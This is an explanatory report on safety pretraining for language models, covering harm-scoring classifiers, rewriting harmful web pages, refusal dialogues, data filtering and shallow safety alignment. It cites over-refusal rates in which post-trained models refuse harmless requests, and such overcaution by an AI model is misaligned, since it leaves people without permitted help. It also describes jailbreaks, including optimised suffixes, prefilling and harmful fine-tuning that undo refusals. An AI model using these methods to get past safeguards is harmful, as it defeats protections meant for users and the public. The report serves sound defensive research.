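# Safety measures in language-model pretraining: moral-education text, refusal dialogues and harmfulness tags

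## Pretraining, refusals and how jailbreaks are measured

Safety pretraining is a group of methods that try to make a language model safer by changing the text it first learns from, starting with web pages. Developers usually train a model on a vast body of text and only then teach it to refuse harmful requests. The main example of safety pretraining is SafeLM, a model from Carnegie Mellon University with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that its measures together cut the rate of successful attacks from 38.8% to about 8%.

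In this recipe, a classifier scores each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) so that developers can filter or rework the harmful ones. Contextual rewriting rewords a harmful page to keep its facts and explain why the subject is sensitive. Refusal dialogues are synthetic conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. Moral-education texts are synthetic articles that teach why some conduct is wrong. Harmfulness tags are special markers placed inside harmful passages so that the model learns to associate them with harm. A decoding method called SafeBeam then avoids continuations likely to lead to the marker. Two later studies vary the recipe. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) inserts a short safety verdict after each passage of text, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal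 and colleagues, 2026) changes when the measures begin.

### From next-token prediction to refusals

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, its only task is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Training compares this prediction with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token a little more likely. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of tokens teaches the model grammar, facts and styles of writing. The process is the same for harmful text, such as a page of harassment, as for a chemistry lesson.

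Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two open base models on 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of them and Google's Gemma-7B for 85.4%. The chat versions of the same models did so for 0% and 2.1%, respectively.

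Post-training makes models more likely to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations, some of which show a harmful request and a refusal. In preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more likely than the worse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) applied three kinds of post-training to the same base models and found that the choice of method matters a good deal. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 65.5% of requests from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests posed both plainly and in disguise. The rate fell to 34.3% with supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% when written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful was added, and 1.2% with preference optimisation.

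These gains came with more over-refusal. The base model refused 6.0% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The rate was 59.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 34.4% after preference optimisation. On a larger set of adversarially worded requests, the preference-optimised model still complied 21.8% of the time. Post-training does reduce harmful answers, and the case for introducing safety measures in pretraining rests on how easily that reduction can be reversed.

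### Why refusals come undone

The early evidence dates from 2024, when Qi and colleagues named the problem "shallow safety alignment". They found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they began the answers of base models, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Both models had already learned in pretraining that a text that opens as a refusal tends to continue as one. Post-training can therefore take a shortcut, raising the probability of a few opening words and leaving almost everything else unchanged.

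The chat models do seem to have taken the shortcut. Qi and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each chat model's next-token probabilities differed from its base model's at each token of a harmful answer. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after them. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' compliance rose from near zero to over 50%.

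Part of the reason is that people don't write training examples in which an answer begins to help with a crime and then refuses, so the model is never trained to stop midway. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that common training methods penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point, which favours changes to only a few tokens.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains this effect mathematically. Training has little to correct where the model already predicts the right token. Suppose the base model gives every token after some position in a refusal a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its predictions at those positions (how strongly they respond to a change in the parameters) then stays below C√(2ε), where C is a constant that limits how strongly the model's raw scores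 respond. As ε shrinks, the model learns less from the later tokens, and nearly all the learning happens at the opening words. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probabilities rise steeply after the opening, but only to about 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals C, which puts no real constraint on the gradient. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect, but its size has to be measured experimentally.

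Further training can undo most of a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, and after six parameter updates its compliance with harmful requests had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The opening tokens of its responses changed most. Earlier work had found that harmless training data can also weaken refusals.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on 256 examples, until it complied with none of their harmful test requests. They then trained it on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, and compliance with the harmful requests rose to 85.7%. In a second version, trained on about 10,000 safety examples, compliance still rose to 59.6%. LoRA, a method that restricts how far training can move the parameters, limited the second version's compliance to 11.0%, but this rose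 to 31.2% when the harmless set grew to 5,000 examples.

Ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance after the 100-example training back to 0%. Guo and colleagues found that copying just the final layer's internal state from the intact model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal words had outscored compliant ones. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognise harm but breaks the connection between recognising it and refusing. They tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from two families, in English.

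Maini and colleagues see this fragility as the reason to act before post-training. Their slogan, "alignment is not unlearning", means that refusals hide what a model absorbed in pretraining without removing it, and they argue that methods for removing it afterwards work poorly. One explanation collected in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gives them some support. According to this explanation, a model being fine-tuned reverts towards its pretraining behaviour because there is so much more pretraining data than later training data. If that is right, including refusals in the pretraining text would change the behaviour the model reverts to. The findings of Guo and colleagues fit their argument less well. If a model still recognises harm and only the link between recognition and refusal breaks, more text about harm will not help much unless it also strengthens that link.

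Post-training can also be made less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained on answers that start harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), ordering the training examples in stages suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly well into the answer. The average drop in their log-probability between positions 20 and 100 went from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before it decides, and the effect of training spreads across the whole assessment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and does not show that safety as a whole is merely an added filter. Pretraining measures are thus one of several candidate remedies, and their value has to be shown in tests.

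### What an attacker may change

A jailbreak is any input or manipulation that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Li and colleagues order the usual tests from easier to harder to defend against, and the order follows how much of the system the attacker can touch:

- The request: the attacker asks outright, and standard post-training copes well with this.
- An optimised suffix: an automatic search, most often Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), finds a string of tokens that makes compliance more likely when it follows the request.
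- The start of the answer: in prefilling, the attacker writes the model's opening words and lets it carry on from there.
- The weights, through benign fine-tuning: further training on harmless data weakens refusals, often without anyone intending it.
- The weights, through adversarial fine-tuning: training on harmful requests with harmful answers does more damage still.

GCG and prefilling both work on the opening words of the answer, where shallow refusals are concentrated. GCG usually targets an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is". Which attacks are realistic depends on how a developer releases the model. Li and colleagues assume a closed service, where customers can send inputs and upload fine-tuning data but the company controls everything else. Someone who downloads an open model can do all of the above and switch off any special decoding method, so a defence that relies on one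 is weaker for open models.

### Attack success rate

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate, or ASR. A researcher sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests, with or without an attack, and a judge (usually another language model) labels each answer. Then:

ASR = answers labelled unsafe ÷ harmful requests in the test

A lower attack success rate (ASR) is safer, but the rate depends heavily on how the judge identifies a success. For example, a model might open 150 of 200 answers with a refusal. Ten of those might apologise and then help anyway. Of the other 50, 30 might give harmful help and 20 might be gibberish or off topic. A judge that only looks for phrases like "I'm sorry" would count all 50 as successes, an ASR of 25%. A judge that checks for harmful content would count 40, the 30 harmful answers plus the 10 that apologise first, an ASR of 20%.

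Real gaps can be far wider. Li and colleagues ran the GCG attack against a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had safety post-training but no safety measures in pretraining. On a set of requests called DirectHarm4, the model failed to refuse 89.93% of the time, but only 21.19% of its answers counted as unsafe compliance. Small models often respond to an attack with incoherent or unrelated text, which is neither a refusal nor useful to the attacker. On another set, AdvBench, unsafe compliance was slightly higher than non-refusal, at 35.70% against 33.93%, so neither rate can substitute for the other.

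Judges that assess content also differ. *Beyond Safe Data* uses GPT-5.4-mini with a strict rubric that counts vague or partial answers, and any expression of willingness, as successes. Nguyen and colleagues used LlamaGuard-3-8B, a safety classifier, and Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. Sam and colleagues followed the SafeLM team in using the judge that comes with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

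Base models need a different test because they do not reliably answer requests. Maini and colleagues recast harmful requests as the openings of texts for the model to complete. Their ordinary base model had an ASR of 44% on these prompts, while Li and colleagues' ordinary base model, which had the same architecture, had an ASR of 9.89%. The two models were also trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, so differences in scoring may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a good reason to compare figures within a study and to be wary of comparing them across studies.

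Chance adds some noise to these results. Nguyen and colleagues report 34.3% for supervised fine-tuning, based on 420 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.2% to 40.5%. Sam and colleagues average over five sampled answers for ordinary decoding. Differences of two or three points on tests of this size are weak evidence of a real difference.

### The shared experimental setup

Most of the experiments on these measures use the 1.7-billion-parameter architecture of SmolLM2, an open family of small language models. Maini and colleagues pretrain on FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), StackOverflow (questions and answers about programming), FineMath (mathematical text) and Cosmopedia (synthetic textbooks and articles). Sam and colleagues use the same mixture and report a total of 600 billion tokens.

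Post-training then combines UltraChat-200k, a set of general conversations, with two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The comparison model, pretrained on unaltered web text, also goes through safety post-training, so any remaining difference should come from pretraining. The one exception is that models with harmfulness tags in their pretraining text also see some tagged examples in post-training, to preserve the association learned in pretraining.

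Finally, the researchers fine-tune each model on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. They measure ASR on the base model, after post-training, and after GSM8K fine-tuning. The last two measurements use four collections of harmful requests: HarmBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. Nearly every model looks safe after post-training, with an ASR close to zero, so comparing the models is more informative after GSM8K fine-tuning.

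These models are weak by current standards. The one that Maini and colleagues trained on raw web data scored 27.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. Such a model can provide little dangerous expertise, so its ASR mostly reflects how readily it complies with requests.

Li and colleagues keep the architecture but change much of the rest. They pretrain on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu alone and post-train on Tulu3, a different collection that includes the same two safety datasets. During fine-tuning attacks, they also mix about 30 of each model's own post-training examples into the attacker's data. This makes their GSM8K test milder than the original, since Guo and colleagues found that even ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

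## Scoring web text for harm, and what removing it achieves

SafeLM's developers use a page's safety score to decide whether to keep the page as it is, rewrite it or turn it into a refusal dialogue, so a scoring mistake affects every later step.

### The rubric

Maini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini give each page in a sample of FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, a score and a brief reason, such as "hate speech" or "financial advice". They instructed the model to give the highest level that applies to any part of the text, without adding up points.

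| Score | Label | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Respectful language; no adult themes, violence or references to illegal activity |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity such as "damn"; references to alcohol; mild romance; casual mentions of stressful topics |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Sarcasm and minor insults; mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer; brief, indirect mentions of political or religious beliefs or controversial topics |
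| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes and insults about social groups; non-graphic sexual content; moderate violence; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs and strong profanity; extremist beliefs and conspiracy theories; detailed references to illegal activity; advice that could lead to harm; encouragement of self-harm or violence |
| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech and violent threats; instructions for illegal or harmful acts; graphic adult content involving illegal activity; personal information published without consent |

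The top two levels roughly match what most people would call harmful, but the lower ones include a great deal of ordinary writing. Read literally, the rubric gives a 1 to a recipe that calls for wine, a 2 to a parish newsletter and a 3 to a local history that mentions a regiment's rifles. One such sentence is enough to move a long page out of level 0. GPT-4o-mini probably applied the rubric less literally, since most of the corpus still scored 0.

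A collection of score-0 pages lacks harmful text, but it probably also contains little about politics, religion and war. Maini and colleagues trained a model on score-0 pages alone, and it was easier to attack than a model trained on everything. Because the rubric is broad, it is hard to know which of the missing material was responsible.

### Two scorers, and the higher score

The team ran two smaller models side by side to score text at the scale of pretraining. One is gte-base-en-v1.5, an embedding model with 137 million parameters. It turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an added final layer maps those numbers to one of the six scores.

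The team trained these embedding classifiers on 30,000 FineWeb pages and 9,000 additional toxic texts, drawn equally from the forum 4chan, a set of machine-generated hateful statements called ToxiGen, and the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments. Safe pages far outnumbered unsafe ones, so the team weighted errors on unsafe pages more heavily during training. The chosen model processes 512 tokens at a time. For longer pages, the team scored each chunk separately and kept the highest score.

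The other scorer is Qwen 2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, which receives the same rubric that GPT-4o-mini did. The final safety score is the higher of the two:

safety score = max(embedding classifier's score, Qwen's score)

If the embedding classifier gives a page 1 and Qwen gives it 3, the page counts as a 3.

The maximum rule favours recall (the share of unsafe pages that are flagged) over precision (the share of flagged pages that are unsafe). An unsafe page goes unflagged only if both scorers miss it, but a false alarm from either scorer is enough to flag a safe page. Maini and colleagues accepted more false alarms to keep harmful text out of the safe part of their data. False alarms are less damaging in their recipe than in plain filtering, because a page wrongly scored 1 to 3 can still reach the model in rewritten form. They are a bigger problem for harmfulness tags, where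 a false alarm teaches the model to link the tag with harmless text.

The team compared the candidate scorers by how well each reproduced a held-out set of GPT-4o-mini's scores. The last column gives F1, averaged over the six levels. F1 combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

| Scorer | Recall at score 1 or above | Recall at score 3 or above | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3.1% | 9.3% | n/a |
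| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 10.4% | 26.5% | n/a |
| gte-base | 77.5% | 68.2% | 0.41 |
| gte-large | 88.5% | 65.6% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 90.1% | 78.2% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89.4% | 52.3% | 0.35 |
| gte-base and Qwen 2.5-7B together | 95.4% | 74.8% | 0.36 |

Of every 1,000 pages that GPT-4o-mini scored 1 or higher, the pair would catch about 954 and the profanity checker 31. The comparison somewhat favors the pair, since profanity checkers aren't designed to catch mentions of religion. But the checker finds fewer than a tenth of the pages even at level 3 and above, and developers have used this kind of filter on real pretraining data.

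The pair still gives a score below 3 to about a quarter of the pages labelled 3 or above, and its F1 score shows that it often gets the exact level wrong. All these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so they count a classifier as correct when it repeats one of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

### Sunglasses and Christmas worksheets

The errors the team describes come from models it tried and rejected. The Llama models returned badly formatted answers about a quarter of the time, so the researchers began each answer in the right format. This fixed the formatting but left the models no room to reason before answering. The models then gave scores of 4 or 5 to many pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0.

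One of those pages describes a computer science student's robotic sunglasses, which lower a shade when a sensor detects bright light. The page opens with a joke about the Earth ending in a ball of fire. Llama 3.1-8B scored it 4, for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A smaller Llama model scored a regional rainfall forecast 3, and the reasons given were financial advice and harmful activity.

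Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a harm score of 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten children, citing "illegal activity". The prompt's only worked example, about overthrowing a government, gives the same two-word reason, so the small model may have copied it.

Neither Qwen 2.5-7B nor gte-base made these mistakes, but Maini and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5-7B, both alone and combined with gte-base, also tends to score pages above 0 when they deserve a 0.

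### Data safety report cards

Maini and colleagues also propose that anyone who releases a pretraining dataset publish a safety report card with it. One part of the card charts how many pages in a sample received each safety score. The other shows the number of harmful phrases per million tokens in each of 14 categories, including violent crime, privacy, hate and elections. The team wrote a list of phrases for each category and counted exact matches with Infini-gram, a tool for searching very large bodies of text.

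The phrase counts are easy to produce and to compare between datasets. They fell along with the safety scores, which gives the scoring some independent support. But they measure topics more than harm. The self-harm list includes "suicide hotline" and the elections list includes "voter suppression", so a page that offers help or reports on an abuse also raises the count. Rewriting harmful pages lowered the counts, but not to zero. Maini and colleagues argue that zero would be the wrong target, because a text cannot explain a sensitive subject without naming it.

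### Removing knowledge

A developer who has scored web pages for harm could delete the ones that score badly. Some companies already do something similar. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for its 2025 open-weights model, according to the model's documentation, as quoted in Fortune (2025). But companies publish little about how they filter or how well it works, so most of the evidence comes from a few open studies.

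The results depend on what the developer wants to remove. Some harms require knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, and the relevant facts appear in a small share of documents. Others, such as writing a threatening message, are a matter of conduct and require only ordinary language and a willingness to comply.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest open test of whether filtering can keep knowledge out of a model, in this case biology relevant to weapons. A language model first listed technical terms from research papers on the subject. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. A weaker filter sent those documents to a small classifier, which could clear them for training. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens,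 with and without filtering. Even the most compute-intensive filtering added less than 1% to training compute.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on knowledge that serves as a harmless proxy for weapons expertise. Because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder version, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, strong filtering lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of random guessing. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%, and one of the milder filters left it almost unchanged.

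At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions dropped from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

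(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

On the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut the above-chance score by about 42% on the ordinary questions and to zero on the harder version. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. But their unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the experiment shows only that filtering can remove part of a small amount of knowledge.

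Their work also shows that a classifier that scores well on test documents may still filter training data poorly. Of the six detection methods they tried, prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on synthetic test documents, with an F1 of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a small fine-tuned classifier that scored 0.94. When they added the prompted model as a second step, the language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. SafeLM's team tested its scorers on real pages, which is a better check, but measuring a filter's effect still requires training a model on the filtered text.

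Deleting whole documents also removes harmless paragraphs along with harmful ones, and it misses a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, classified individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep related biology intact. One version of their method keeps the medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a placeholder.

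Rathi and Radford measured the result as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The largest filtered models had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could match them on medical text with about 1/30 of the computing when the filter removed documents, and less than 1/7,000 when it replaced tokens. Both methods worked better as models grew.

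Randomly flipping a small share of the labels made filtering much less effective. A weak classifier could still work if it removed text aggressively and the model was large enough, though the model then learned everything else somewhat less well. This lends some support to SafeLM's preference for recall.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering holds up well against the kind of further training that undoes refusals. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on harmless encyclopedia text, the models' scores on the biology questions did not rise. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. This makes sense, since harmless text cannot teach a model the harmful facts that filtering kept out of its training data.

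Deliberate retraining is a harder test, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology, over ten times what the best post-training defences withstood. But a much simpler attack bypassed the filtering, because the models could use the missing information well when given a passage that contained it. A filtered model with a search tool can therefore do much better than its test scores without one suggest.

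In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a test of how hard it is to reverse filtering. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on sequences of amino acids, much as language models are trained on words. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

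Filtering out viral proteins reduced how much larger models improved on viral proteins, but had almost no effect on their improvement on other proteins. In one task, models predicted how mutations change a protein, and were scored on how well their ranking of mutations matched laboratory results (1 is a perfect match). On viral proteins, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest, while the gain was only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

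Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the ability. The most expensive recovery, for the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 in computing.

Both estimates assume that the attacker already has the right data. That assumption is reasonable for these models because viral protein sequences are mostly public. Weapons-relevant text may be much harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. Filtering an open model's training data therefore protects most when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere, and little when anyone can download it.

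It is less clear whether larger models would be harder to restore. In the protein study, the resources needed for recovery rose steeply with model size, and so did the amount of fine-tuning data needed relative to pretraining. But Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed proportionally less fine-tuning data. Maiwald and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so their comparison between sizes is less certain.

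### Removing bad examples of conduct

Filtering has a much weaker record when the aim is to change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models from the SafeLM team, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned each model on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. Separately, they tried few-shot attacks, in which the prompt opens with several examples of an assistant complying. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better, and it was substantially more vulnerable to the few-shot attacks.

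Some exposure to toxic text may even help. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models pretrained on increasing amounts of it. Models that saw more toxic text became better at recognising toxicity and represented it internally as more distinct from other features. They produced more toxic output before post-training, but post-training then reduced it more easily. Past some point, adding more toxic text can instead make a model harder to steer.

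O'Brien and colleagues suggest that both sets of results can be right. A model learns precise facts from few documents, so removing those documents keeps it from learning the facts. A tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests can emerge from almost any text, and a model may need to have seen bad conduct to recognise and avoid it.

Rathi and Radford's experiments help explain the difference. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while still answering general ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of general questions. So a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows almost nothing about. Rathi and Radford think it does this by telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. (The model trained with whole documents removed did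 badly, refusing general questions almost as often as medical ones.)

The same shortcut would not work for toxic language, because threats consist mostly of words that also appear in harmless text. The shortcut also helps little with finer distinctions. The filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A model needs to make a similarly fine distinction to help someone report harassment but refuse to help someone commit it.

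The evidence for exposing models to harmful text is still fairly limited. The toxicity experiments cover only one kind of harmful text and do not establish how much of it is best. They also used toxic text in its original form, whereas SafeLM's developers rewrite much of the harmful material before training on it.

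## Rewriting harmful pages so that they explain the harm

Contextual rewriting uses a second language model, the writing model, to reword a harmful page instead of deleting it or leaving it unchanged. Deleting a page that praises a massacre would also remove any facts it contains, and keeping it would train the model to write more praise. Maini and colleagues, for example, want a model to know about the Holocaust and to understand it as a tragedy.

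Rewriting is better suited to changing a model's behaviour than to removing dangerous knowledge. The model that rewrites a page has to keep its ideas, so people can still learn about a weapon from a rewritten page. Li and colleagues argue that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into harmful behaviour, so safe text may not guarantee safe behaviour either.

The rewritten pages make up SafeWeb, a corpus of more than 100 billion tokens. Maini and colleagues started from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and gave each page a safety score. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3, and they used pages that scored 4 or 5 to make refusal dialogues.

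### Seven formats, one audience

The team wrote a set of prompts and picked one at random for each page. They mention 12 prompts and print seven, which turn a page into:

- a podcast episode
- a textbook chapter
- a script for a teacher to read aloud
- a TED-style talk
- a conversation between a parent and a child
- a conversation between two friends
- a script for a YouTube Kids video

All seven are for middle-school students, roughly 11 to 14 years old. Most instruct the model to keep every core idea, reword anything harmful, and explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive. Several also require an encouraging ending. For example, the two friends finish by deciding to learn more or talk to a trusted adult.

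The strictest rule is that every sentence must be safe when read alone. Maini and colleagues were concerned that a line taken out of context could be traumatic or work as propaganda. Another reason for the rule is that long pages are split up during training. SafeLM trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, according to locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face. A warning in a long page's first paragraph may therefore end up in a different sequence from the passage it refers to. An explanation right next to the sentence it explains is more likely to stay in the same sequence.

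The rule also makes some subjects harder to teach. For example, a good explanation of how propaganda works usually quotes propaganda, and a quoted slogan is not safe when read alone.

The prompts also describe the topic to the writing model as sensitive, whatever the page is about. They could describe even a recipe that calls for wine, which has a score of 1, as "a very sensitive topic" for children.

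### How the prompts changed

In an early prompt, the team asked Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, to write a short preamble about the challenging topic and then summarise the text's main points without explicit details. The results were too sanitised and often skipped critical details. In a second version, the team asked the model to open with a disclaimer and rephrase the text. The results explained the context better but were sometimes wordy and still left out key points.

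Maini and colleagues found that a script for a teacher worked best, keeping more of the facts while making each sentence safe by itself. The new prompt described the students as young, with "malleable minds", and included instructions to rephrase ideas instead of dropping them. It also included the principle that "avoidance is not a solution to safe upbringing".

They also had GPT-4o write example answers and suggest changes to the prompts, sometimes asking it specifically how to reduce omissions. They tried the prompts on web pages and Wikipedia articles, using Llama and Qwen models of several sizes, and judged that Llama-3.1-8B best balanced speed, fluency and depth of context.

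These judgements seem to rest on reading the outputs, since the team doesn't report how many facts each version kept. The final teacher prompt is also much shorter than the one that worked so well. Neither of its two sentences includes an instruction to keep all the ideas.

### The Duluth postcard

Maini and colleagues illustrate the method with a web page about a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption gives the year, 1920, and describes two Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground. It adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest of the page is website clutter, such as an image count and an invitation to comment.

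Llama-3.1-8B turned this into a conversation in which a child asks about an old postcard of people "hanging from trees". The parent calls it a difficult and sad picture, explains that lynchings are a painful part of the country's history, connects them with racism, and talks about equality and kindness.

The rewritten text keeps the postcard, the hanging and the word "lynchings". It removes the clutter and adds a cause and a moral judgement that the caption lacks. But the part of the conversation that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the town, the year, the number of victims and the fact that they were Black. It also leaves out the souvenir trade, arguably the most revealing fact in the caption, because it shows how openly people accepted the killings. The parent speaks of "very hurtful things" but never says that anyone died. The parent blames the violence on a lack of respect for "people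 who are different from us", which assumes that the reader does not belong to the group the mob attacked.

The model invented the trees. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Duluth Lynchings*, a mob hanged Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie from a light pole on 15 June 1920, after a false accusation of rape. The caption does not mention what the men were hanging from, so the model added trees, as in the usual image of a lynching.

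The original caption was also neutral in tone. A model that learned to imitate it would write in the style of a museum label, so the example shows the drawbacks of rewriting more clearly than the benefits. A page that mocked the victims would have been a better test.

### Harmful phrases and general ability

Maini and colleagues describe the fall in harmful phrases after rewriting as significant but give no overall figure. Any rewording would cause some of this fall, because only exact matches count. The count also misses pages like the Duluth one. The list for violent crime includes "mob lynching" but not "lynching", and the caption contains none of the listed phrases, so its count was already zero before rewriting.

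The team also checked whether changing the pretraining text had made the models less capable. They compared four data mixes on nine tests. The third and fourth mixes each add to the one before. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Raw web text | Score-0 pages only | Plus rewritten pages | Plus refusals and moral education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 45.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
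| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 76.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 18.8 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 35.2 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Winogrande (working out what a word refers to) | 57.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
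| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 27.4 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| **Average** | **42.8** | **42.7** | **43.5** | **42.9** |

The averages support the team's conclusion that the measures do not make the model worse overall, but the differences are too small to show that it got better. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports 72 training runs in which changing only the random starting point and the order of the data moved the results by 0.16 to 0.49 points. The tests were not identical to SafeLM's, but the comparison suggests that gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points are noise and that the 0.7-point gain from raw text to the mix with rewritten pages is weak evidence. More than half of that gain comes from Winogrande.

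Some scores also fell, which the average does not show. The final model solved 4.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 7.0% for the raw-text model. Rewriting does not seem to have caused the drop, because the score was 7.7% before the team added refusal dialogues and moral-education text.

The fall on TriviaQA, from 35.2% to 33.3%, is a bigger problem for the case for rewriting. Rewriting is supposed to preserve facts that deletion would lose, but on this test of factual recall, the model trained with rewritten pages scored 33.0%, lower than the 34.6% of the model trained on score-0 pages alone, with the others deleted. Scores on MMLU, which also tests knowledge, moved the other way, but they are so close to guessing that they are weak evidence.

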